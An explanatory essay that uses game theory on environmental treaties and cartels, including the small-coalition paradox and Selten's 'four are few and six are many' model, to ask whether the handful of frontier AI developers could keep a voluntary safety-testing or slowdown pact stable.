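# Whether the small number of frontier AI developers escapes the small-coalition paradox

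## The small-coalition paradox and why the number of developers matters

The small-coalition paradox is a finding in the game theory of voluntary agreements. When several parties would all gain from a costly common effort and nobody can force them to take part, stable agreements tend to have few members. Large agreements do occur, but mostly where they require little beyond what the members would have done anyway. Economists worked this out in the early 1990s for environmental treaties, where the parties are nearly 200 countries.

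A frontier developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a company may trail and still qualify, but a strict cut-off leaves only a handful. A safety pact is an agreement among these companies to take costly safety measures, such as slowing development, testing for longer or withholding a release. Treaties among 200 countries do badly in the theory. A pact among a handful of companies would not obviously do better, even though it would have far fewer members.

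### Public goods and free riding

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. A stable climate is the case economists have studied most. Such goods are prone to free riding, which *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) defines as receiving the benefits of a public good without contributing to the costs. In terms of narrow self-interest, a country does best when all the others cut their emissions and it does not. In the two-player version, the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not contributing, whatever the other does. So neither contributes, and both end up worse off than if both had.

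People in the AI industry now describe their position in much the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, who acknowledged that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the problem as one of public goods, in which every actor gains when others invest in safety but would rather the others paid for it.

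A safety pact partly fits this picture. If one developer's testing prevents a catastrophe, it protects rival developers, their customers and people who have never used a chatbot, but that developer alone pays for the staff and computing time and accepts the weeks of delay. Safety also provides a narrower commercial good. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier AI firms share an interest in avoiding an "AI Three Mile Island", an accident that, like the American reactor accident of 1979, would make the public lose trust in a whole industry. Careful firms would suffer along with careless ones, but purely self-interested firms would still leave the precautions to others.

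A developer that delays a model may lose customers and investors to one that does not. Staying out of a pact can therefore bring a developer more sales, as well as the safety that the pact's members provide. Countries collectively bear all the damage from climate change, whereas AI developers would bear only a small fraction of the damage from an AI catastrophe. A pact that included every developer and perfectly served their joint interest could therefore still do much less than the public would want. The closest parallel in climate economics is what Nordhaus calls temporal free-riding, where people today enjoy the benefits of high emissions and later generations suffer the damage.

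### Three developers and a testing rule

Suppose that three companies, A, B and C, train all the frontier models, and that each could hold back its new models for three months of testing. Testing by any one of them makes the world a little safer for all three, but the tester loses more by testing than it gains from the added safety, so without a pact nobody tests. Suppose also that if two of them test, each gains more from the two rounds of testing than it loses by doing its own.

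A and B sign a pact. They are now a coalition, a group of players who choose their actions jointly. C is an outsider and acts for itself. If C also joined, the three would form the grand coalition, which includes all the players.

If A left, B would have no reason to go on testing alone, so all testing would stop. A would save the cost of its own tests but lose the safety from both companies' tests, leaving it worse off under the assumption just made. The same is true of B. Economists call such a pact internally stable because no member would gain by leaving. C benefits from both rounds of testing without paying for them. If it joined, it would add a third round that would cost it more than the extra safety is worth to it, so it stays out. This makes the pact externally stable, because no outsider would gain by joining. The pact is also self-enforcing, because the members keep to it out of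 self-interest, without a court or government.

The three companies would be better off as a group if C tested too. But a coalition of all three would be unstable, because any one of them could leave and count on the other two to keep testing.

If testing became so expensive that it was worthwhile only when all three companies took part, A and B would stop if C walked away. C would know this and join. The grand coalition would become stable, but only because the pact had become less valuable. The tests would cost everyone more and protect no better than before. The paradox is that the companies could not sustain full cooperation when tests were cheap, even though they had more to gain from it then.

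### Where the finding comes from

Two papers usually get the credit for identifying the small-coalition paradox. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, showed that profitable and stable coalitions of countries exist but tend to include only a fraction of the countries involved. Members could enlarge the coalition by paying others to join if countries could commit themselves in some way. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two quite different models, and in both, treaties achieved little more than countries would without cooperating when many countries shared the resource. In this line of work, typically two or three countries join, according to the literature review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026).

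The other half of the paradox, that large coalitions achieve little, also appeared early. A discussion-paper version by Carraro and Siniscalco (1991) already found large stable coalitions where countries' environments depended little on one another. Barrett then stated both halves in *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). He concluded that a treaty with many signatories can last if the gap between cooperating and not cooperating is small, but not if it is very large. He explained that when many countries share a problem, each causes only a small part of it, so the loss of one member barely affects the rest. The remaining members have little reason to cut back their own efforts, so a country has little to fear from leaving.

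Nordhaus named the paradox two decades later, describing coalitions as "either small or shallow". A shallow pact demands little costly action beyond what its members would do anyway.

The stability test is older than the environmental work. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, devised it for price cartels, where a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without restricting its own output. Applying the test to AI developers therefore returns it to firms, but Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, pointed out that this use needs care. If firms may lawfully cooperate, they can sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it, so their agreement need not be self-enforcing. If they may not, they have trouble negotiating openly, and the assumption that members settle on the best joint plan becomes less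 plausible. Which case applies to AI developers depends on how competition law would treat a safety pact. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* presents compulsory insurance as attractive partly because it could shield the industry from antitrust law in matters of safety practice.

Not all theorists accept this pessimism. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, observed that the consensus rested on worked examples with particular formulas. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasted the "small stable coalitions" thesis with a rival "grand stable coalition" thesis that draws on a different branch of game theory. Grabisch and colleagues trace the disagreement to one assumption about what happens after a member leaves. Coalitions stay small if the remaining members carry on, but if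 any departure destroys the whole agreement, everybody stays because leaving is pointless. Kováč and Schmidt (2019) use a related mechanism in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*. Countries in their model can break off talks and resume them later, so a country that walks out delays the agreement for everyone, itself included, instead of leaving behind a slightly smaller treaty. Large and effective coalitions can then be stable if countries are patient enough.

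So whether a costly slowdown lasts depends a good deal on what developers expect the others to do if one large developer quits. If everyone knew that the others would quit too, each member would have a strong reason to stay. But a single mistaken or reckless departure would then end the pact.

### What a small number might change

The hopeful argument starts from Barrett's own conclusion in the FAO report that where only a few countries exploit a resource, an effective agreement can last and may raise well-being considerably. When there are few players, each is pivotal, meaning that its departure changes what the others do. A coalition of three would also be negligible among 200 countries but is a near-grand coalition among four companies, meaning one that leaves out only one or two players in a small group.

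A handful of companies should also be easier to watch than an industry of hundreds, and they already have some practice working together. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from their models. They did this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft. Because this cooperation protects each company's own business, it is weak evidence that the same companies would accept a delay for everybody's safety.

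*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) gives the hopeful view some modelling support. It suggests that small, decentralised groups may help sustain cooperation on responsible AI research, where one might have expected a universal set of principles to work best. The result applies only loosely here, because small groups within a large population differ somewhat from a small industry.

Easy monitoring probably does less to help developers cooperate than people suppose. Barrett's 1998 paper includes a model in which every signatory keeps its word, and this assumption made little or no difference to how many countries could sustain full cooperation. In that model, the countries that never sign limit what a treaty can achieve. Inspections can only catch companies that break a promise, so they don't address companies that never made one. In the same paper, three countries are too many for full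 cooperation on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others. To judge whether, say, five developers could cooperate, one also has to know what they would give up and gain under a pact.

Rivalry is the first reason to doubt that the small number of frontier developers escapes the paradox. These developers sell similar products to many of the same customers, and Axios wrote in July 2026 that a lab that slows alone risks commercial and technological defeat. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field. They would have less need to ask for this if they expected a voluntary pact to hold. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the tools for coordinating across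 the frontier do not exist yet, and that signatories of the July petition disagreed with one another in their published comments.

The number of frontier developers may also grow. US labs and policymakers fear that a slowdown at home would give the lead to China, where developers of open-weight models are closing the gap. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify them. Each release therefore gives advanced capabilities to people who are not party to any agreement.

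### Coverage, depth and durability

People arguing about whether AI developers can cooperate often conflate three questions: whether a pact can cover nearly all developers, whether it requires much of its members, and whether it lasts when new developers enter. We can't infer the other answers from a yes to one of them.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that wide coverage does not imply depth. Nearly every country belongs to it, and it is the standard example of a treaty that worked. Yet in Barrett's 1998 account the gains from cooperation itself were small, because a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. The difficult part was to bring in poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The depth of the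 convention on biological diversity is even harder to judge. It might merely have written down what countries would have done anyway, or it might have achieved something close to full cooperation, and Barrett's FAO report notes that "One datum supports both views: almost every country signed the convention." Likewise, a list of the companies that have signed an AI safety commitment does not show how deep the commitment is.

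Broader agreements may also be less durable. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, found a trade-off between agreements that are narrow, deep and long-lived and agreements that are broad, shallow and short-lived. If something similar holds for AI, a pact that recruits every developer by requiring little of each could collapse sooner than a narrower, stricter one.

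External stability concerns only outsiders who are already in the game, not new entrants, and the standard models keep the number of players fixed. A pact among all of today's frontier developers could therefore pass both stability tests and still come under strain once another company reached the frontier, because that company would not have signed the pact and its competitors would already be holding back.

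## Coalition theory: how large a stable pact is among few players

A very simple game is enough to determine how large a stable pact will be. Suppose each of N companies decides whether to contribute to safety, for example by testing for three months before a release. Contributing costs a company 1 and gives every company, including the contributor, a benefit of b, which is less than 1. A company that contributed on its own would lose more than it gained, so none does.

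A coalition of k companies decides jointly whether to contribute. If all its members contribute, each receives b from each of the k contributions and gives up 1, for a net payoff of kb − 1. The coalition contributes if kb is at least 1 and otherwise does nothing. The smallest profitable coalition, k*, is therefore the smallest whole number that is at least 1/b. If b is 0.4, for instance, 1/b is 2.5 and k* is 3. This threshold doesn't depend on the total number of companies, so it would be 3 in an industry of five or of fifty.

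A coalition of exactly k* members is stable for the same reason as the two-company pact in the first section. If one member leaves, the rest stop contributing, so the leaver saves 1 but loses k*b, which is at least 1. By convention, a company that is indifferent stays in. In a larger coalition, the others would carry on, so a leaver would save 1 and lose only b, the benefit of its own contribution. Once k* companies have signed, nobody else joins, because an outsider would give up 1 and gain only b.

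### Five companies and three values of b

With five companies, each contribution costs 1 and is worth 5b to the group, so the group gains k*(5b − 1) from k* contributions and would gain 5(5b − 1) if all five companies contributed. Three values of b give quite different pacts.

| Benefit b | Members (k*) | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Group's gain | Gain if all five contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
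| 0.22 | 5 | 0.1 | no outsiders | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4 | 10 |

When b is 0.22, every company joins and the pact achieves the whole available gain, but that gain is small because each company spends 1 to get back 1.1. When b is 0.6, the available gain is twenty times as large, but only two companies sign. Even the three outsiders, who gain 1.2 each, would do better in a full pact, where each would gain 2.

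A pact of all N companies is stable only if the remaining N − 1 would give it up when one leaves, which requires b(N − 1) to be below 1. Each company's net gain from a stable full pact is therefore always less than 1/(N − 1). That ceiling is half the cost of a contribution for three companies, a quarter for five, and about half a percent for 200 countries. Having few companies helps somewhat, but in this game all five companies would stay in a pact only if the benefit of safety to each barely exceeded its cost.

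The difficulty also disappears at the high end of the scale, where b is above 1. Each company would then test out of self-interest, just as industrial countries would have banned ozone-depleting chemicals. The pact is weakest between the two extremes, where a contribution greatly benefits the industry but is not quite worthwhile for the company that makes it.

Karp and Simon, who use the same game in other units, point out that lowering the cost of contributing can leave the group worse off. Suppose a round of testing is worth 1 to each of the five companies and costs the company that runs it 4.1. All five join, and together they gain 4.5. If a better method cuts the cost to 3.9, four companies are enough to make testing worthwhile for those taking part, so one leaves and the group's gain falls to 4.4. The loss is small, and further cost cuts would soon make up for it. Still, better testing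 tools would not necessarily bring more companies into a voluntary pact, and might lead some to leave.

### Why repeated dealings don't settle the matter

One natural objection is that the companies deal with each other year after year, so they could punish whoever leaves. Barrett's *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999) takes up this objection for countries, and its 1998 working paper version sets out the model in full. If z countries contribute, each contributor gets dz − c and each country that stays out gets bz. The cost of contributing, c, is larger than d, so no country contributes alone. The benefit d is at least as large as b, which allows for cases where a country benefits more from the others' efforts if it makes one too. Setting c to 1 and d equal to b gives the game above.

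Game theorists had long known that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however many of them there are. They can do so with a strategy called Grim, in which everyone contributes until somebody fails to, and then nobody ever contributes again. No country would risk setting off this collapse by failing to contribute, and once it had begun, no country would gain by contributing alone.

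Barrett objected that the countries would never let the collapse continue. After a single lapse, they would all be better off forgiving it and starting again, and treaty negotiators can meet and agree to do so. A threat is credible only if it survives renegotiation, meaning that the countries that must carry out the punishment prefer, as a group, to do so.

Getting-Even, a relative of tit-for-tat, does best on this test. It requires a country that has broken the agreement to make amends by contributing while the others stop. During that period, each punisher gets b from the offender's lone contribution. If they forgave the offender and all went back to contributing, each would get dN − c. They will therefore punish only if b is at least dN − c, that is, if N is at most (b + c)/d. As the number of countries grows, the punishers give up more by suspending cooperation, and above this limit they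 would rather forgive.

A milder punishment, in which only some of the others stop contributing, doesn't raise the limit. Barrett shows that those who kept contributing during the punishment would want to return to full cooperation immediately, and letting the punishers compensate each other doesn't change the result.

His claim that three countries can be too many and 200 can be few comes from this formula. Two players can always sustain full cooperation, and with b and d both at 3 and c at 4, two is also the limit. With b at 2, d at 3 and c at 10, the limit is four, although full cooperation would be worth having among six or seven countries. With b and d at 1 and c at 149, the limit is 150. Each country then spends 149 to receive 150, so the large agreement holds for the same reason as the five-company pact at b = 0.22.

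The working paper also models the problem as a single round in which countries first decide whether to sign. The limit on membership is then (d + c)/d, which equals the limit under repetition when b = d. So if a contribution is worth as much to a free rider as to another contributor, repetition does not allow a larger pact. If it is worth more to contributors, repetition with credible punishments supports slightly fewer members than the single round.

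The assumption about renegotiation is, if anything, more plausible for AI developers than for countries. The heads of five companies can talk within a day, and each answers to investors who would not want them to prolong a costly punishment. Having few developers makes a pact easier to negotiate, but it also makes it easier for them to agree to drop the threats that would hold the pact together.

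In Barrett's single-round model, deciding whether to sign is a game of chicken, since each player wants the others to form the coalition. If the players choose one after another, the first N − k* stay out and the last k* sign, because by then the coalition cannot form without them. A company that could commit early and publicly to staying out would therefore leave its rivals to form the coalition.

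### When companies choose how much to do

Contributions in the linear game are all or nothing, but a real company can test for one week or for twenty. Many models therefore let each player choose an amount of effort q, at a cost that grows with q². The standard example, which goes back to Barrett's 1994 paper, still gives every player the same benefit from each unit of effort, whoever makes it.

The example again has five companies. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every company, and effort q costs the company making it q²/2. A company on its own chooses an effort of 1. Each member of an n-company coalition chooses n, because the members maximize their combined net benefit. With three members, total effort is 11: three from each member and one from each outsider. A member nets 6.5 and an outsider 10.5. If a member leaves, the other two cut back to an effort of 2 each, total effort drops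 to 7, and the leaver still nets 6.5. If a fourth company joined, its net benefit would fall from 10.5 to 9. Three is therefore the stable size, since no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Karp and Simon show that a stable pact has three members however steeply the cost rises with effort. Their formula implies that these three secure 100% of the available gain if there are only three companies, 67% if there are four and 45% if there are five, compared with about 0.03% for a climate pact when there are 200 countries. A pact of three could therefore do a fair amount of good in a five-company industry, although more than half of the possible gain would still be lost.

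Other versions change the stable size only a little. If the cost of an extra unit of effort rises ever more steeply, at most two players join. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019), a reply to Karp and Simon, finds the same limit of two when each additional unit of damage is worse than the last, an assumption many people make about catastrophic risk. In a 2006 model by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, where the coalition moves before the outsiders, a stable coalition can have up to four members.

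In a market of five equal companies, stable pacts of two, three and four would cover 40%, 60% and 80% of the market. Pacts of three or four would count as near-grand coalitions, but a pact of all five isn't stable in any of these models.

### First movers and membership thresholds

One of the oldest ways to get larger coalitions out of these models is to let the coalition move first. This attracts more members, but *Stable International Environmental Agreements* explains why they do only slightly more than they would have done without a pact. A coalition that moves first has a reason to do more, because it considers the benefit to all its members, but this is almost cancelled out by its incentive to hold back, because it knows outsiders will do more if it does less.

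A group of developers could certainly publish a testing schedule and leave the others to respond. The model's second step, in which outsiders test more because the coalition tests less, is harder to believe. A company that saw its rivals cutting back on testing might well do the same. If each contribution is worth the same no matter how many others are made, as in the five-company game, outsiders don't respond at all, so moving first makes no difference.

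A membership threshold can get every company to sign. Suppose b is 0.4 and the pact becomes void unless all five companies sign. Each company then gains 1 if they all sign and nothing otherwise, so all five sign. This is the logic behind clauses that bring a treaty into force only after a certain number of countries have ratified it.

The weakness is the same one Barrett found in Grim. If the fifth company refuses, the other four would each gain 0.6 by going ahead without it. The refuser expects this, and so expects to get 1.6 instead of 1. Only a threshold of k* is credible, because only then would the remaining companies actually give up. Barrett adds that most treaties end up with more parties than their threshold requires, which suggests to him that these clauses mainly help countries coordinate.

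Developers could easily write such a condition into a pact, and it is attractive to promise to slow down only if every competitor does. But in this game, four companies would not abandon a testing regime because the fifth had stayed away, so the threat to do so is empty. Commercial rivalry, which the game leaves out, may make the threat more believable, because four companies that went ahead would lose business to the fifth. A court could also hold them to the condition, if competition law allowed the contract.

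### Foresight about further exits

The usual stability test assumes that a company thinking of leaving expects all the others to stay. In the rival approach from the first section, the company expects the whole agreement to collapse. Grabisch and colleagues describe a middle position, in which a farsighted company considers who else would leave after it did and where the departures would stop.

Suppose b is 0.6 in the five-company game, so that two members are enough to make contributing worthwhile. In a pact of four, each member gains 1.4. If one company leaves and the other three carry on, it gains 1.8, so the pact fails the usual stability test. But a pact of three isn't stable either. One of the three would leave as well, the last two would stay, and the first leaver would end up with 1.2 instead of 1.4. A farsighted company foresees this and stays in the pact of four. The five companies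 then gain a total of 8 out of a possible 10, compared with 4 under a pact of two.

A full pact still fails, because the fifth company knows that the other four will stay together and that it can get 2.4 outside the pact instead of 2 inside. Foresight also makes no difference when b is 0.4, because a company leaving the full pact would expect the others to settle at three members, which gives it 1.2, more than the 1 it had as a member. When b is 0.6, the pact of two remains stable, as well as the pact of four. If a third company joined the two, one of the three would leave, so the larger pact can form only if two outsiders join at the same time.

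Of the assumptions that enlarge coalitions, foresight probably fits AI developers best. There are few enough of them for each to anticipate how the others would respond, and each knows that its exit would be widely reported. However, the argument requires all of them to make the same forecast. If one company in a four-member pact wrongly believed the other three would stay, it would leave, and the pact would shrink to two.

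### Exit costs

A company might also stay because leaving carries a penalty. In the linear game, a member that leaves an oversized pact saves 1 and loses b, so a penalty of 1 − b is enough to keep it in. The penalty needed falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as b rises from 0.4 to 0.6. This reverses the paradox, because pacts with more to gain need a smaller penalty to hold them together.

Grabisch and colleagues studied exit costs in a more elaborate setting, where countries join or leave one at a time and the moves that benefit a country most are the most likely. Their worked example has four countries, three of which suffer from pollution. Without an exit cost, the process always ends with a pact between two of the three affected countries. Based on the example's payoffs, that pact captures only about a third of the available gain. The unaffected country gets 4.5 outside the coalition and about 3.08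 in the full coalition. Once the exit cost reaches the difference, 1.424, no country wants to leave any coalition.

Even then, the full coalition forms with a probability of only about 19%. It forms only if the unaffected country moves first, and that country has a reason to do so only because the model counts its entire stand-alone payoff as a gain from starting. Otherwise, two affected countries sign and the third sees no reason to follow. An exit cost keeps members in a large coalition but doesn't bring them in. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries would choose the paths that lead to full membership, because it leaves the three affected countries better off and the unaffected one no worse off.

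Part of the exit cost could be reputational. A developer that publicly signed a safety pact and then quit might lose employees who believed in the pact and customers who chose the developer for its caution. If the pact required only a few weeks of testing, the prospect of those losses could be enough to keep the developer in. But if it required a year's delay, the exit cost would have to be roughly half the cost of that delay, and reputational losses alone seem unlikely to be that large. The model also assumes that countries ignore the exit cost when they decide whether to join, whereas a company's lawyers would notice it and might advise against signing.

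Penalties on every outsider avoid this problem because they give companies a reason to join as well as to stay. Barrett credits trade sanctions against non-members with stopping free riding under the Montreal Protocol. To copy this, developers would need something that outsiders want and members could lawfully withhold.

### Costs that flatten out

The small size of stable coalitions in the quadratic models depends on how costs rise with effort. Karp and Simon separate the cost to a joining company of its own extra effort from the benefit it gets when existing members increase theirs in response. If the cost of each further unit of effort rises at an increasing rate, the members' response soon becomes too small to attract anyone. If that cost levels off instead, members respond strongly to a newcomer, and a coalition of any size can be stable, including one of all the players.

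Their example concerns countries that can replace coal with gas or with solar power. Applied to testing, with invented numbers, it shows how a weaker option can enlarge a pact by making it worse to leave. A full test costs the company that runs it 3.9 and is worth 1 to each of five companies. If it is the only option, four companies join and the fifth benefits without testing. Suppose there is also a light check that costs 0.25 and is worth 0.1 to each company. Four companies on their own would prefer the light check, because it leaves each of them with 0.15 instead of 0.1. So if one company left a pact of five, the others would switch to the light check, and the leaver would get 0.4 instead of the 1.1 it had as a member. All five therefore stay and carry out the full test, which secures the whole available gain of 5.5.

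The result is fragile. If the full test cost 3.8, four companies would keep doing it after the fifth left, so the fifth would leave. The only stable pact would then be three companies doing light checks, for a group gain of 0.75. Karp and Simon warn that the stability of large coalitions can be sensitive to particular values, and that suitable cost functions might be hard to create in practice. With smoothly rising costs, they find that five members are stable only if the cost of extra effort rises nine times more slowly beyond the level a four-member coalition would choose.

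*Stable International Environmental Agreements* raises the further problem that a coalition that has not yet recruited everyone must be doing very little if newcomers join only because existing members multiply their efforts in response. In one example, with 100 countries and a stable coalition of 23, the entry of the last member multiplies each country's effort by 130. Even so, the 23 do almost nothing compared with what all 100 would do together.

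This criticism is less damaging in a small industry, as long as the pact includes everyone. The same formula allows a stable coalition of five, in which each company's effort rises about 18-fold when the fifth member joins. If these five are the whole industry, they do as much as they jointly should, but if a sixth company stays outside, each member does only about a tenth of what it would do in a pact of all six.

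Whether costs flatten out depends on what the pact requires. A testing programme has large fixed costs in staff, tools and secure computing, but once a company has paid these, further tests may be relatively cheap. Delay probably costs little in the first week and more in each later week, as customers leave and rivals release better products. A pact on testing is therefore more likely to meet Karp and Simon's condition than a pact on delay.

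### Unequal companies

All the models so far, except the four-country example, treat the players as identical, but AI developers differ. In *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, Finus and McGinty (2015) let the benefits of the common effort and the costs of providing it vary between players. With identical players, they get the familiar result of a stable coalition of three. If players differ only in their benefits or only in their costs, stable coalitions are usually even smaller, unless three of the members are alike.

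A coalition of all players can be stable, even without payments between members, if the players with the largest benefits have the lowest costs. The gain from such a coalition can be very large. Finus and McGinty call this the anti-paradox of cooperation.

Their stability condition is easier to interpret as a limit on the share of the work each member will do. Members with low costs do more of the work, because that minimizes the total cost. Let r be the other members' combined benefit divided by a given company's own. The company stays only if its share of the work is at most 1/(1 + r²/2). A company with a fifth of the members' total benefit has r = 4 and will do at most a ninth of the work. A company with half the benefit will do up to two thirds, and one with a tenth will do only about 2.4%.

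Five equal companies would together accept only five ninths of the work, so their pact fails. Suppose one company receives 80% of the benefits, another 14%, and three others 2% each. The most work they would accept is about 97% for the first, 5% for the second, and less than 0.1% for each of the small companies, which adds up to slightly more than the whole job. All five can belong to a stable pact if their costs lead them to divide the work in roughly these proportions, but the three small companies would do almost none of it. Grabisch and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding by Pavlova and de Zeeuw, in which unequal countries formed larger agreements without reducing emissions much, because the additional members had little to contribute.

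There is some reason to expect the right pattern among AI developers. The market leader has the most to lose from an accident that discredits the whole industry, and its lead makes a delay easier to bear. A company in fourth place has less to protect and may fear that any delay will put it out of business. Yet the differences in the example are enormous, and companies that all train models near the frontier are unlikely to be so unequal. If the leader did differ that much from the rest, a pact covering all five would mostly formalise what it was willing to do for its own sake, and the smaller companies could go on training new models much as before.

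## Oligopoly theory: what changes when the players are market rivals

The models in the previous section don't include market competition. Companies benefit from one another's tests, but none takes customers from a rival that is busy testing. Oligopoly theory, the study of industries with only a few sellers, includes this rivalry. Much of it concerns cartels, groups of firms that agree to sell less to raise the price.

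### A cartel that sets the price

In the market that d'Aspremont and colleagues studied, identical firms sell the same product and some of them form a cartel that sets the price. The remaining firms, called the competitive fringe, take this price as given and expand output until another unit would cost more to make than it sells for. Cartel members each produce less than this to keep the price up. Since everyone sells at the same price, a fringe firm always earns more than a member. Members also earn more with each firm that joins, so they always want others to join. The economist George Stigler had described this result in 1950, writing that other firms give the promoter of a merger every encouragement except their participation.

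D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that if the number of firms is finite, at least one size of cartel is stable, whereas Stigler had concluded that cartels would tend to fall apart. The proof begins with a single firm that acts as price leader and earns more than it would under ordinary competition. If no fringe firm wants to join it, this "cartel" of one is stable. If a firm does want to join, the resulting cartel of two is internally stable, because a member that left would lose exactly what the newcomer gained by joining. The same reasoning applies to a third firm, and so on, until the cartel either reaches a size that nobody wants to join or leave, or includes every firm. The proof fails only if each firm is so small that its departure doesn't affect the price, so every member gains by leaving.

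The theorem doesn't guarantee a large cartel. In the paper's worked example, the only stable size is three whenever there are at least four firms, the same size as in the quadratic games of the previous section. With five firms, the example's formulas give each member of a three-firm cartel a profit of 0.137, slightly more than the 0.136 it would get by leaving. A firm that joined as the fourth member would earn 0.149, slightly less than the 0.151 it earns outside. The three members raise the price from 0.50 to 0.55, while a cartel of all five would raise it to 0.67. The industry gets about 43% of the extra profit that a full cartel would bring.

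This model's fringe fits small producers that can't influence the price. A frontier developer that stayed out of a pact would probably be as large as some of the members, and would know that its decisions affected the market.

### Selten's three stages

Selten (1973) gave outsiders this influence in *A simple model of imperfect competition*, whose subtitle, "where 4 are few and 6 are many", summarizes the result. In his model, n identical firms make the same product. Each firm's profit is its output times the profit per unit, 1 − X, where X is the industry's total output.

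The firms first decide simultaneously whether to take part in cartel bargaining. Those that take part then propose quotas, which are upper limits on output. A set of quotas becomes binding if every firm it covers proposes it. Finally, all the firms choose how much to produce, and no cartel member can exceed its quota.

Selten solved the game backwards. Without a cartel, each firm produces 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)². If a cartel forms, its best joint quota is 1/2 however many firms remain outside, and its members divide this equally. With m outsiders, each member earns 1/(4(n − m)(m + 1)) and each outsider earns 1/(4(m + 1)²).

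A member of a full cartel therefore earns 1/(4n). If one firm stays out, the cartel formed by the others produces 1/2 in total. The outsider's best response is to produce 1/4, which leaves a margin of 1/4 and a profit of 1/16. This profit is the same however many firms are in the industry, while a member's share shrinks as the number grows. A member therefore stays when there are three firms, because it earns 1/12, but would rather be the outsider when there are five, because it earns only 1/20.

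With four firms, the two profits are exactly equal. Selten's solution still has all four bargaining, because if two firms stayed out, either of the others would earn 1/24 by bargaining and only 1/25 by staying out too. But even a small advantage for outsiders would undo full membership.

### What happens at five firms and above

Because the firms are identical, Selten looked for a solution in which they all behave the same way. With five or more firms, they can't all join the bargaining, since each would then prefer to leave. He therefore had each firm join with a certain probability, chosen so that no firm could do better by always joining or always staying out. A worthwhile cartel forms only if enough firms happen to join.

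| Firms | Chance that a given firm bargains | Chance of a cartel | Expected profit per firm | Profit per firm if cartels were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.1250 | 0.1111 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.0625 | 0.0400 |
| 5 | 52.6% | 22.2% | 0.0304 | 0.0278 |
| 6 | 18.6% | 1.3% | 0.0205 | 0.0204 |
| 7 | 23.8% | 1.0% | 0.0157 | 0.0156 |
| 8 | 10.7% | 0.06% | 0.0124 | 0.0123 |
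| 9 | 15.9% | 0.09% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

The chance of a cartel drops very sharply between four firms and six, and with ten or more it is below 0.01%. But Selten's own analysis doesn't support the conclusion that a fifth frontier developer makes cooperation hopeless.

With five firms, a cartel of four is also an equilibrium. Each member earns 0.0312, compared with 0.0278 without a cartel, and the outsider earns 0.0625. If a member left, the remaining three would no longer gain by restricting output, so the leaver would fall back to 0.0278. If the outsider joined, its profit would drop to 0.05. The cartel is therefore both internally and externally stable, and in the terms used for safety pacts it is a near-grand coalition.

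Larger industries have such equilibria too. The cartel is always the smallest one that gains by restricting output, which in this market means slightly more than half the firms (four out of six, five out of seven or eight). The smallest profitable coalition grows with the industry, rather than staying the same size as in the linear game of the previous section, because additional outsiders take sales from the members and a small cartel cannot raise the price enough to compensate. Members gain less in these larger industries, though. With six firms they earn only about 2% more than without a cartel, compared with 12.5% more with five.

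Selten called these partial cartels "quite attractive" but set them aside because they treat identical firms differently. With five firms, the outsider earns twice as much as a member, and no firm has a better claim to that position than the others. If every firm insists on being the outsider, no cartel forms. The 22% figure is therefore the chance that five identical firms, unable to agree on who stays out, happen to form a cartel anyway.

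### Whether unequal companies could settle who stays out

Selten ended by calling for a model in which firms have different costs. Bos and Harrington (2010), in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms*, studied a related case in which firms differ in production capacity. The firms set prices repeatedly, and cartel members divide their sales in proportion to capacity. Outsiders charge just under the cartel's price and sell everything they can make.

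A firm that joins the cartel raises the price, because the cartel then controls more of the industry's capacity, but the firm has to cut its own sales. For a very small firm, the effect on the price is negligible but the loss of sales is not, so it stays out. If joining is profitable for one firm, it is also profitable for every larger firm. When firms are patient enough, there is always a stable cartel made up of the largest firms. Differences in size can therefore determine which firms stay out, which Selten's model leaves open because its firms are identical.

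AI developers differ in computing capacity, revenue and reputation, which gives them more basis for settling who joins a pact than Selten's identical firms had. If the smallest developer stayed out, the pact would still cover most of the market. That would be less reassuring for safety than for prices, because a company with a small share of sales can still train a dangerous model. Outsiders may also grow. Bos and Harrington report that Chinese producers stayed outside a vitamin B1 cartel and expanded so much that the cartel's share of world sales fell from 70% to 52% in three years. Their model leaves out such growth because it treats capacities as fixed.

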